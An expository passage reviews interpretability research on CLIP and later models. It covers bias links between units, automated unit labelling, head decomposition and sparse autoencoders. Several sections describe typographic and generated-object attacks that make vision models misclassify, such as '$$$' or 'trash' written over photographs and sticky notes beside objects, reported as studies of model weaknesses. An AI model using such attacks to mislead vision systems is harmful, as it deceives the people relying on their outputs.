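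The neighbours of other words help show what closeness means here. The nearest words to "Jesus" include "Christ", "God" and "Bible", and the nearest to "Xbox" include "Gaming" and "Nintendo". The nearest to "France" include "Paris" but also "Francis", so spelling has some influence, but it can't explain the result for "Terrorist" and "Muslims", which are spelled very differently.

A weaker point is that the closeness may not be independent of the shared response, because the vectors presumably include the terrorism unit itself, and a single very active unit can contribute a lot to a cosine. If all 2,560 units were on the same scale, with one at 30 standard deviations for both words and the rest at one, that unit would account for 900 of a total squared length of 3,459 and would supply 0.26 of the similarity. Recomputing the figure without the unit would settle the matter, but Goh and colleagues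 don't report doing so. They also don't report which words are nearest to "Muslims". "Muslims" can be among the nearest words to "Terrorist" even if dozens of other words are nearer to "Muslims".

Goh and colleagues measured both the shared response and the closeness using pictures of words, so neither result shows which captions CLIP would choose for a photograph of a Muslim.

### Immigration, gorillas and Pepe the Frog

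There is less evidence for the other harmful links. OpenAI's announcement lists unit 395, an "immigration" unit that responds to Latin America. The paper calls it an "illegal immigration" unit in one place and an "Immigration"/"Mexico" unit in another, and counts it among the links that seem "Americentric or even racist". The paper gives no activations or labelled images for the unit, so the strength of the claimed shared response is unknown.

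The announcement also reports that unit 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, and compares this with earlier photo-tagging incidents. The publications don't give the share of the unit's images that show either, or say whether it responds to other dark-furred animals.

This shared response could have several causes. The unit might respond to a visual feature the pictures share, such as dark colouring. The captions might include racist comparisons, which CLIP would have learned the same way it learned to associate hats with politicians. Or the network might have used one unit for two separate concepts.

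Goh and colleagues usually use feature visualization to tell such cases apart. For example, a unit in an older classifier responds to both cars and cats' heads. The optimized images showed a complete cat's head, including whiskers, and separately the chrome and corners of a car. The team concluded that the unit detects two different things, rather than a feature they share, such as headlights that look like cats' eyes. In CLIP, they found cases in between, such as a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings but are otherwise unrelated. They don't report a test of this kind for unit 1257.

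*Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a relatively small number of extra training examples, designed to break an inappropriate correlation, could correct it. This seems plausible for a correlation learned from captions, but less so for two concepts packed into one unit by chance. In its announcement, OpenAI was more pessimistic and expected such biases to remain whether or not a developer trained the system further.

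The strangest link is a shared response in a combination of units rather than a single unit. Goh and colleagues added up the activations of the units that respond to Russia on a map, and found that the combination responds strongly to Pepe the Frog. They describe the cartoon as a symbol of white nationalism in the United States, allegedly promoted by Russia. They doubt that Russians would see it as a symbol of their country, and suggest that CLIP learned "Russia as understood by the US". The result would be more convincing with numbers, and with a comparison showing that the units for another country, such as Canada, don't respond to Pepe when added up in the same way.

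Someone who inspects units one at a time could easily miss a link like this. CLIP can often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but OpenAI found no San Francisco unit, and the concept didn't break down neatly into units such as "California" and "city" either. A network that can represent a city without a dedicated unit can also represent a prejudice that way.

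### From units to captions

To find out whether a link affects the output, one needs to know how a unit influences the score of a caption. Goh and colleagues use an approximate formula for this score:

logit = x_img · W · x_text / (|x_img| |x_text|)

x_img lists the activations of the last layer's units for the image, and x_text is the embedding of the caption. W is a table set during training, with one row for each unit and one column for each entry of the text embedding. Dividing by the two lengths, as in cosine similarity, keeps the score from being high just because the activations are large.

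Multiplying W by x_text gives each caption its own list of weights, one for each unit. Each unit adds its activation times its weight to the top line of the formula. Suppose a caption gives three units the weights 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2, and an image activates them at 3, 0 and 1. The top line is then 1.5 + 0 − 0.2 = 1.3. If the second unit's activation rises to 2, the top line becomes 1.5 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.5. The length of the image vector also grows, from 3.16 to 3.74, and the score rises from 0.41 to 0.67 (taking |x_text| as 1).

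The formula is an approximation because the pooling step weights some positions in a unit's grid of activations more than others, and those weights depend on the image. The formula treats pooling as a fixed linear calculation, which it would be if every position held the same activations. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is "somewhat extreme".

A few units can carry a lot of information in a calculation of this kind. The team trained a simple classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 categories that used an average of three units per category. The correct category was among its top five guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. This accuracy is poor by modern standards but remarkably high for so few units.

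The formula also works in reverse, so a program can search for the text that gives a chosen unit the greatest weight. For a unit that responds to prisons, the search produced strings such as "mason correctional corrections". The team picked its examples by hand from 28 such searches, so they don't show how often the method works.

### Emotions as sums of units

CLIP has dozens of units for emotions. The happiness unit responds to smiles and to the word "joy", and the surprise unit responds to slang such as "OMG!" and to faces that are mostly hidden. English has many more words for feelings than CLIP has emotion units, so Goh and colleagues used the formula to find out how the network represents so many feelings with so few units.

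They took emotion words from the "feeling wheel", a chart a therapist designed in the 1980s, and put each word into three phrases, such as "i am feeling jealous". For each phrase, they calculated the weights W · x_text. They then used sparse logistic regression, a method that separates groups using few variables, to find the units whose weights best distinguish each emotion from the others. They removed by hand some units that respond to bigrams, or pairs of adjacent letters or words.

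Each result is a combination of units. "Jealous" is success plus grumpy, "bored" is relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" is soft smile plus heart minus sick. Some of the units aren't emotions, such as the lightning unit in "powerful" and the unit for the years 2000 to 2012 in "embarrassed."

Some emotion words are also linked to units for groups of people. "Accepted" draws on the LGBT unit, "confident" on a unit for being overweight, and "pressured" on a unit for Asian culture. The link between "accepted" and the LGBT unit may exist because many captions under pictures of Pride flags are presumably about acceptance. A unit for mental illness, which responds to words such as "depression" and "therapy" and to insults such as "psycho", contributes to "stressed", "anxious" and "mad". Goh and colleagues conclude that CLIP probably uses problematic correlations to caption expressions of emotion.

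These findings bear on the third, causal meaning of "linked", because the formula predicts that raising the Asian-culture unit will raise the score of "pressured". If the prediction holds, Asian lettering in the background of a portrait could make CLIP more likely to describe the person as pressured. Even small changes would matter, because a caption that gains 0.01 in similarity over a rival becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to that rival.

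The team tested the formula's predictions by intervention. For each recipe shown, they raised the last-layer activation of the unit with the largest role while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. Because the image was blank, nothing in it could have caused the rise. This is the study's strongest direct evidence of a causal link between a unit and a word.

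However, the check covered only the top unit of each recipe, so the team never tested the Asian-culture unit if it was not the top one for "pressured". A blank image also activates few other units that could influence the score, so the check is a good test of whether a unit raises or lowers a word's score but a poor guide to how much it would change the score for a real photograph. The regression selects units that distinguish one emotion from others, and these may not be the units that affect the score most. The team reports that the score for the intended word rose, but not whether the scores for other emotion words also rose. If "pressured", "calm" and "proud" all rose by the same amount, CLIP would still choose the same caption.

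Goh and colleagues also used a mathematical method to group the emotion words by their weights. With two groups, they roughly recovered the two scales psychologists often use for moods, pleasantness and arousal. With seven, they nearly recovered a well-known list of emotions (happy, surprised, sad, bad, disgusted, fearful and angry), except that a category related to affection replaced "disgusted". Much of this structure may come from the text network, which had learned from captions how people write about feelings, because each set of weights is the text embedding multiplied by a fixed table.

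### When a written label overrides the object

CLIP's errors on images with added text are the clearest sign that words and pictures drive the same units. Unit 1330 responds to piggy banks and also to the string "$$$", so the team wrote "$$$" over photographs from ImageNet, in eight places that covered about 7% of the pixels. A classifier built on CLIP's activations then labelled 36.4% of 1,000 photographs as piggy banks. When the team wrote "trash", which activates a unit for waste containers, the classifier labelled 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. The team had found both strings by searching for units that respond to text, so the shared responses predicted the errors. The experiment shows that the writing changed the output, but it doesn't prove that the effect runs through unit 1330 alone, because the team changed the image and not the unit. Writing doesn't always change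 the classification. *Reading Isn't Believing* (Noever and Miller Noever, 2021) reports that CLIP classified an apple labelled "bee" as a bee with more than 98% confidence, but that a small "bike" written on a Model T Ford didn't change its first choice.

Later models make this error much less often, but those in published tests still make it. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed 1,162 scenes, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and asked models to choose between the object and the word. RN50x4, the model that Goh and colleagues studied, chose the object 98% of the time when the word was covered. When the word was visible, it chose the object 33% of the time, less often than the 50% expected from guessing. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average. It fell by about 8 points for Claude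 Sonnet 4, a vision-language model from 2025 that takes images and text and answers in text, and by about 3 points for GPT-4o, a similar model from 2024.

The evidence on models released in 2026 concerns a different weakness. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, printed two texts on top of each other, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading, and showed them to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. People read the shaded text correctly 96% of the time. No model exceeded 1%, even when told where to look, although most read the outlined text almost as well as people did. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read the shaded text with at least 93% accuracy. The test contains no pictured objects, so it doesn't show whether these models would still mistake a clock for a taxi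 because of a note beside it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests that question with printed stickers and a household robot.

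## Naming units automatically and tracing their effect on the output, 2022 to 2024

Nick Cammarata sorted about 650 images to establish what CLIP's Trump unit responds to. At that rate, covering all 2,560 units in the last layer of RN50x4 would mean sorting about 1.7 million images, and would show only what activates each unit. Goh and colleagues had checked how units affect the output only for the top unit for each emotion word they showed. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers worked on both problems, mostly separately. Some wrote programs that describe units in words, and others calculated how much each part of CLIP adds to an image's embedding.

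Automatic labelling wasn't new, but *Network Dissection* could choose only from its fixed list of concepts.

### Descriptions in free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed list of concepts with free descriptions in English. Its program, MILAN, starts from the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly and masks everything except the regions where the unit is active. To learn how people describe such a set of regions, the team had three crowd workers describe the set for each of about 20,000 units from seven networks.

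From these, the team trained one model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would write the description d for the set of regions E. A second model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

with λ set to 0.2. The second term penalizes descriptions that would suit almost any unit. One of the team's examples is a unit that activates for patches of grass near animals, but not for grass alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would write "animals" for its images with probability 0.10 and "grass near animals" with probability 0.06, and that the probabilities for any unit at all are 0.02 and 0.0005. "Animals" then scores −2.30 + 0.78 = −1.52, and "grass near animals" scores −2.81 + 1.52 = −1.29. The more specific description wins, although people are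 less likely to write it.

Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are and reaches 1 when they are identical. On four networks not used to train it, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and *Network Dissection* scored between 0.21 and 0.25. These scores are hard to translate into a share of correct labels. In a later comparison on the same human descriptions, in *DeViL* (2023), MILAN averaged 0.362 and two newer captioning models averaged 0.381 and 0.382.

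MILAN sometimes mislabeled units. It described one as "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", and it described a unit that responds to sea life as "similar color patterns". It also missed the cupcakes in a unit that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. This last kind of mistake is the most serious when looking for links between concepts, because a label that names only one of two concepts hides that the unit responds to both.

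### Letting CLIP choose the label

MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions, and *CoSy* (2024) points out that this limits its use on tasks far from that collection. Oikarinen and Weng's *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) avoids the problem by using CLIP to describe units. It needs unlabeled images and a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word. The method then records how strongly each image activates the unit under study, which can belong to any vision network, and looks for the word that CLIP matches best with the images that activate the unit most.

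The scoring rule has the same form as MILAN's, with CLIP's probabilities in place of the trained models. It takes the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly and multiplies together one factor for each, close to 1 if CLIP gives the word a very high probability for that image. A complete mismatch multiplies the total by 0.002 on the strongest image and by 0.03 on the hundredth, so the strongest images count somewhat more. The program then subtracts a term for how well the word fits the other units in the layer. In Oikarinen and Weng's main test, 95.0% of the labels were right with the full rule, compared with 15.9% when they used only the cosine similarity between the unit's activations and CLIP's scores.

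That test used the units in the final layer of an ImageNet classifier, each of which corresponds to one of 1,000 categories, so the correct label is known. The test was easy because the program chose from a list of the 1,000 category names and used images from ImageNet. With images from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in other categories, accuracy fell to 46.2%. When the program chose from 20,000 common words, Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the label was in meaning to the category name. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53 on a scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.30 for *Network Dissection* and 0.28 for MILAN.

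Units in the hidden layers have no known correct labels, so people had to judge the labels they were given. Two evaluators looked at 500 randomly chosen units and scored each label 1, 0.5 or 0 according to how well it fitted the ten images that activated the unit most strongly. The average score was 0.655 overall and ranged from 0.41 to 0.82 depending on the network and layer. In a larger study, crowd workers rated the labels 3.57 out of 5 on average. They rated labels drawn at random from the word list at 2.61, not far below the midpoint, which shows how readily people see a connection between a word and ten images.

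Both studies also labeled units using only the images that activated them most strongly. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled more widely, the labels generally suited the top 0.1% of images but were often only slightly related to images in the top 1% and 5%. CLIP's Africa unit has flags among its strongest images and faces further down, so these methods would probably have labeled it "flags".

The program also confuses a concept with things that accompany it. It labelled a unit that probably detects stripes "zebra", and one that probably detects blue "underwater". Oikarinen and Weng reported as a strength that it named the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units using images that contained no dogs. But this means that the label can come from CLIP's own associations rather than from the pictures. If CLIP associates headscarves with terrorism, the program might label another network's headscarf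 unit "terrorism", and an auditor would blame the wrong network.

### An agent that runs experiments

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect both describe a fixed set of images. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which can make new images to test its guesses. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), a user asks MAIA's vision-language model what a unit encodes, and the model uses a set of tools to form and test hypotheses over several rounds before it answers.

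*AnyBottle* (2026) reuses MAIA to label concepts learned by another program, and reproduces MAIA's instructions. The model can request the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate pictures from written prompts, edit existing ones, and measure how strongly the unit responds to any of them. It writes short programs to combine these tools. If a unit responded to photographs of Mike Pence beside a campaign sign, for example, the model could edit out the sign and check whether the activation fell. MAIA's advantage is that nobody has to devise and run a test for each unit.

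In this version, no formula scores the candidate labels. The model is instructed to stop when it is confident, and the program makes it conclude after 25 rounds. Confidence does not reliably indicate accuracy, and the result depends on how well the model interprets its own experiments and how faithfully the image generator follows instructions. If the edited photograph still shows half a campaign sign, for example, the test is invalid. MAIA's original code used a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and can reuse the results of earlier experiments.

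MAIA's experiments still concern only the unit's activation. Hernandez and colleagues had also tested the effect on the output, using MILAN's labels to choose units to delete. They trained a classifier on ten ImageNet categories, with the correct category name written in the corner of half the training pictures. Its accuracy was 69.9% on ordinary pictures but 58.8% on pictures with a random name in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting just 13 of these units raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points. The team used those same pictures to decide how many units to delete; when they did not, the gain was 3.1 points. Applying the same procedure to all the units, regardless of label, gained less than 1 point. The labels therefore helped identify units that contributed to the error, although deleting them did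 not recover most of the lost accuracy.

### Splitting CLIP's image vector into parts

Deleting units one by one is slow and doesn't show how each unit produces its effect. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) used the fact that one type of CLIP model builds its embedding by addition.

These models use a vision transformer in place of the convolutional network in RN50x4. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a vector. One extra vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image and collects information as it passes through the layers. Each layer has two steps. In the first, several *attention heads* each take a weighted average of the vectors, with weights that depend on the image, multiply it by a learned table and add the result to the class token. In the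 second, a set of ordinary units processes each vector separately and adds its result. No step overwrites what came before, so the final class token is the sum of everything that the layers have added to it. Multiplying it by a fixed table P gives the image's embedding:

embedding = P · (starting value) + Σ (contributions of the heads) + Σ (contributions of the units)

A head's contribution is itself a sum over patches, so we can calculate how much head 11 in layer 21 added because of the top left patch. (The network also rescales its vectors before the last multiplication, and the calculation uses the scale measured for each image.) Each piece is a vector in the same space as the caption embeddings, so its inner product with a caption's embedding measures how much that piece raises or lowers the match with the caption.

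To find out which pieces matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced them with their average over many images, which removes any information specific to one image. Doing this to the direct contributions of all the ordinary units lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L-14. Doing it to the heads in all but the last four layers also had little effect. The 64 heads in the last four layers therefore supply nearly all of the direct contributions that matter for classification in this model.

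### TextSpan: describing a head in words

The heads' contributions lie in the same space as the captions, so a program can describe each head by finding sentences that capture how its contribution varies from image to image. The algorithm, TextSpan, works from a pool of 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote, and proceeds as follows:

1. Record the head's contribution for each of a large number of images.
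2. Compute the inner product of every sentence's embedding with every recorded contribution.
3. Choose the sentence whose inner products vary most across the images.
4. Remove the part that lies along the chosen sentence from all the contributions and all the remaining sentences, and return to step 2.

The removal prevents repetition. If a head mainly responds to colour and the first sentence chosen is about red, a nearly identical sentence about scarlet would explain almost nothing more, so the next choice might be about blue. To check the result, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's contribution with the part its sentences could express, and replaced everything else with averages. With 60 sentences per head, accuracy on ImageNet was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model.

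The sentences for some heads share an obvious theme, such as shapes (a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval), numbers (four people, six subjects and the number ten) or places (photographs taken in Arizona, Alberta and Rio de Janeiro). Other heads are harder to summarize, such as head 3 in layer 21, whose first sentences concern a timekeeping mechanism, the Canadian lakes, Andorra and a sports challenge. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, may have one only in combination with other heads, or may respond to something that no sentence in the pool describes. The last possibility matters for research on bias because the prompt asked ChatGPT for general image characteristics. A head that linked a religion with violence could be described properly only if the pool happened to include sentences about both.

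Splitting the sum by patch instead of by head shows which parts of the image make it match a caption. For the text "Photo taken in Paris, France", the patches that contributed most to one location head covered the Eiffel Tower. When the team used such maps to separate objects from their backgrounds, they classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method they tested. Such a map could help decide whether a photograph of Pence matches the word "Trump" because of his face or because of a sign behind him. It would not be conclusive, because by the last few layers each patch's vector also contains information that earlier layers gathered from other patches.

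### Removing the background heads

Gandelsman and colleagues then used the descriptions to break an unwanted link. Waterbirds is a test collection that combines photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. The model has to decide which of the two kinds of bird it sees, and CLIP often follows the background. The team read TextSpan's sentences, marked by hand the heads that register geographical or scenic location, and replaced their contributions with averages. The model needed no further training. These are the results for ViT-L-14:

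| Photograph | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. The intact model had correctly classified slightly under half of the landbirds over water. Changing how the network represented the background changed its classification of the bird, so the link between the two was causal in this model. The 2021 study lacked this kind of evidence for the link between "Muslim" and "terrorism".

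Two things weaken the result as a general remedy. Replacing ten heads chosen at random also raised accuracy on the worst group, to 57.7% in the best of five trials, so some of the gain may not depend on choosing the right heads. The effect also varied widely between models. For the smaller ViT-B-16, accuracy on the worst group rose from 45.6% to 57.5%, compared with 52.3% for random heads. For the larger ViT-H-14, it rose from 37.2% to 43.3%, still worse than guessing, and accuracy on waterbirds over water fell from 69.8% to 62.3% because the background had been helping with those pictures.

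The method also requires someone to suspect in advance that the background is influencing the output, and to know which heads to remove. A location head responds to all kinds of places, so removing it to break the link between a region and a crime would also remove much of the model's information about deserts and subway stations.

### Following a unit through later heads

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found that units influence the embedding mainly by changing what later attention heads pick up. Their 2023 study could leave the impression that ordinary units hardly matter in these models, since the units' direct contributions are almost the same for every image.

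An obvious way to measure a unit's whole influence is to remove it and run the rest of the network again. But other units often make up for the loss, so a unit can seem unimportant when it isn't. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore isolated one route, which runs from the unit to the patch vectors, from there through the later heads to the class token, and on to the embedding. They call the contribution along this route the second-order effect. For unit n and image I it is

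φₙ(I) = Σ (activation at patch i × attention of head h to patch i) × (P · table of head h · output weights of unit n)

where the sum runs over all patches and all heads in later layers. The first bracket depends on the image. The second depends only on the trained weights, so one can compute it without any image at all. Suppose a unit has an activation of 2 at one patch and 1 at another, and a later head gives these patches attention weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Through this head, the unit adds 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7 times a fixed vector.

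In ViT-B-32, a small version of CLIP with 12 layers, the units in layers 8 to 10 have the largest second-order effects. Replacing the second-order effects of all the units in layer 9 with their averages reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Replacing the units' activations instead and rerunning the later layers reduced it only to 52.3%, because the later layers partly compensated. In a larger model, ViT-L-14, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

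Each unit has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The effect points in nearly the same direction each time, so it can be approximated by one vector per unit, multiplied by a number that depends on the image. Making this replacement for a whole layer hardly changed ImageNet accuracy. However, the single direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, and 11.0% of the variance in the effects of removing the unit outright. ImageNet accuracy is a poor test of whether the remaining variance matters. For example, the approximation could discard a small contribution towards the caption "criminal", which no ImageNet category would reveal.

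The calculation also leaves out a unit's effects on which patches later heads attend to and on the activations of later units. The study gives good evidence that a unit influences the output more through later heads than directly, but it does not measure what share of the total influence goes through them.

### Writing a unit as a sum of texts

A unit's direction lies in the same space as the caption embeddings, so a program can approximate it with a weighted sum of them. Gandelsman and colleagues used a standard procedure that picks texts one at a time, each fitting what the earlier ones left unexplained. They tried sums of 4 to 128 texts, from pools of up to 30,000 common words or about 28,000 image descriptions. With 128 texts per unit, accuracy came close to the original model's.

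A sum of 128 words uses a small share of the pool of 30,000, but embeddings in ViT-B-32 have only 512 entries, so 512 independent words would be enough to write any direction exactly. The words with the largest weights are therefore more informative than those with the smallest, which may be there only to correct small errors. Some weights are negative, so activating the unit moves the image's embedding away from that text.

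The leading descriptions for unit 2914 in layer 9, for example, are of a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. The program chose "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet" from the pool of single words. The Bullmastiff and the motorhome fit poorly with the idea that the unit links cars and suits through wealth. Gandelsman and colleagues consider the unit polysemantic. The text is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

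Unit 2914 also doesn't show that text can reveal what pictures miss, because its strongest images already include cars and boats. The team reports that the texts match the objects in the ten strongest images. The top 50 images even included concepts that the four leading texts had left out.

The better evidence comes from an attempt to fool CLIP. In an example from Gandelsman and colleagues, the texts for units that favour "dog" over "cat" include "elephant", so adding an elephant to a picture of a cat should make CLIP more likely to answer "dog". Few people would guess this link, and photographs of dogs wouldn't suggest it. To test such links, the team picked the 100 units that best separate two categories and collected the 25 words with the greatest weight in their texts. A language model then described scenes combining these words with one of the categories, and an image generator drew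 them. The team removed by hand any pictures that showed the wrong object.

Of 100 pictures of dogs made this way, CLIP classified an average of 22.7 as deer. The team also made pictures with the words whose embeddings lay closest to the difference between the two categories, and CLIP classified 3.3 in 100 of these as deer. For ships mistaken for trucks, the figures were 5.7 and 0. The units' texts thus predicted errors that closeness between embeddings did not. The advantage was less certain for birds mistaken for frogs, at 8.0 against 5.0, with wide variation between the three runs. The text probably reveals links that the units' strongest images would not, but the team did not test this by trying words taken from those images. Like the 2021 experiment that wrote "$$$" over photographs, this one changed the pictures and did not alter the units.

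Researchers later extended the approach of describing a component by what it contributes. In 2025, Bu and Gandelsman applied it to ResNet-based CLIP models, the type in which Goh and colleagues had found the Trump unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, where researchers had begun to study learned combinations of units instead of single units. One such combination had seemed dead, meaning no known input activated it. A description based on its effect on the output suggested that it concerned video games, and the researchers used that description to find text that activated it.

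## Sparse features in place of neurons, 2023 to 2026

Researchers had begun to study learned combinations of units, called *features*, in language models. Two problems with single units, both already seen in CLIP, led them to features. Goh and colleagues found that some units are polysemantic, and some concepts, such as San Francisco, have no unit of their own. OpenAI suspected that CLIP stored the city "either as a direction or as some other more complex manifold". A direction is a pattern across many units, for example one unit high, another half as high and a third low, and none of these units needs to mean anything on its own.

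In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for both the polysemantic units and the missing ones. Under their *superposition* hypothesis, which other researchers challenged in 2026, a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. In small networks trained on artificial data, they found that superposition allows extra compression when each concept is absent from most inputs, but causes "interference" between concepts.

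For example, suppose a layer with two units stores three concepts as the directions (0.8, 0.6) for a politician, (0.6, −0.8) for his campaign hat and (−1, 0) for dogs. The reading for a concept is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the matching entry of the concept's direction, or zero if that sum is negative.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Politician reading | Hat reading | Dog reading |
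|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician, strength 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Hat, strength 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog, strength 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Politician (5) wearing the hat (2) | 5.2 | 1.4 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to both the politician and the hat, but the readings distinguish them. The readings become inaccurate when overlapping concepts appear together. For example, a picture of the politician with a dog, each at strength 5, gives the activations −1 and 3, and the readings for the politician and the dog both fall to 1. The overlaps can be much smaller in a real layer with thousands of units.

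### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, much simpler network that learns them from recorded activations, without labels. Let x be the list of activations that a layer produces for one input. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, turns x into one number per feature:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

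The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from those numbers:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction with one entry for every unit in the layer, and together the directions form the dictionary. Training adjusts w, c, d and b over many inputs to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on every active feature, which pushes training to reconstruct each input from only a few features. The penalty includes the length |dᵢ| as a factor because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

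Suppose the three directions from the table form the dictionary, with each wᵢ equal to dᵢ and with b and every cᵢ at zero. For the politician wearing the hat, x is (5.2, 1.4). The politician feature is 5.2 × 0.8 + 1.4 × 0.6 = 5, the hat feature is 5.2 × 0.6 − 1.4 × 0.8 = 2, and the dog feature is zero. The decoder reconstructs x exactly from the two active features, 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (5.2, 1.4), so the loss is just the penalty of 7λ.

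However, the penalty does not always keep concepts separate. A fourth item pointing in the same direction as this picture's vector could rebuild it alone with an activation of √(5.2² + 1.4²) ≈ 5.39, for a penalty of 5.39λ. If the politician wears the hat in most of his photographs, the penalty can push training toward a single "politician in his hat" feature. A merged feature may therefore reflect how often two things appear together in the autoencoder's training pictures.

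### Where a link goes when the concepts come apart

Unit 1 responds to both the politician and the hat, but neither of the two features does. The features' directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. A researcher who inspected only this dictionary would find no link between them.

The link may still affect the output. Suppose this layer is CLIP's image embedding, and the caption with the politician's name has the embedding (1, 0). Before normalization, the politician feature at 5 adds 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the image's dot product with that caption, and the hat feature at 5 adds 5 × 0.6 = 3. A hat on an empty chair would then raise the image's match with the politician's name, even though the hat feature responds only to hats. If this layer is earlier in the network, later units and attention heads can combine features in the same way.

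In other dictionaries the link might show up as an angle between the two features' directions. If the hat's direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the politician's, a hat at strength 5 would add 3 to the politician reading. The two features might also often activate on the same pictures, but this is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because two accurate detectors will activate together whenever a photograph contains both things. A picture of the hat alone that activates the politician feature would be much stronger evidence.

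### Claude 3 Sonnet

Before 2024, researchers had applied sparse autoencoders mostly to small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model that accepts text and images. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word). The autoencoders' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

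The autoencoders were trained only on activations from text, yet many of their features also responded to images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge activated for photographs of the bridge, and it was the most active feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each language tested. At weaker activations it also responded to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reader's notes, objects that naming the feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of its activations are for something other than the bridge. The objection is fair and applies equally to CLIP's Africa unit, whose strongest images were flags. But Templeton and colleagues had measured how well the label fitted at each level of activation and reported that the fit declined as activations weakened.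 They also argued that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

Holding the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value made the model describe itself as the bridge. This is causal evidence that the feature's direction affects the model's output, but it doesn't establish how much the feature contributes at the levels that ordinary inputs produce.

CLIP had no unit for San Francisco, but Sonnet had a feature for it. The smallest dictionary contained one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. Sonnet is a different network, so this doesn't show how CLIP stores the city, but it fits OpenAI's guess that CLIP stores it as a direction. The number of features for a concept also depends on the researcher's choice of dictionary size. Someone who looks for a link between San Francisco and homelessness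 might find it in one of the eleven features and miss it in the other ten.

The team also measured how close features were to each other. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was near features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, farther from those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite, and farther still from those for tourist attractions in other countries. These neighbours are about what one would expect from any account of the bridge, and a small angle between two features is likewise weak evidence of prejudice without a baseline.

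One test followed a link into later layers. The prompt was a sentence in which John asks to be alone, followed by "John feels". To find the features that favoured "sad" over "happy" as the next word, the team removed each active feature in turn and ran the rest of the model. They also computed a cheaper estimate called attribution:

attribution of feature i = fᵢ(x) × (g · dᵢ)

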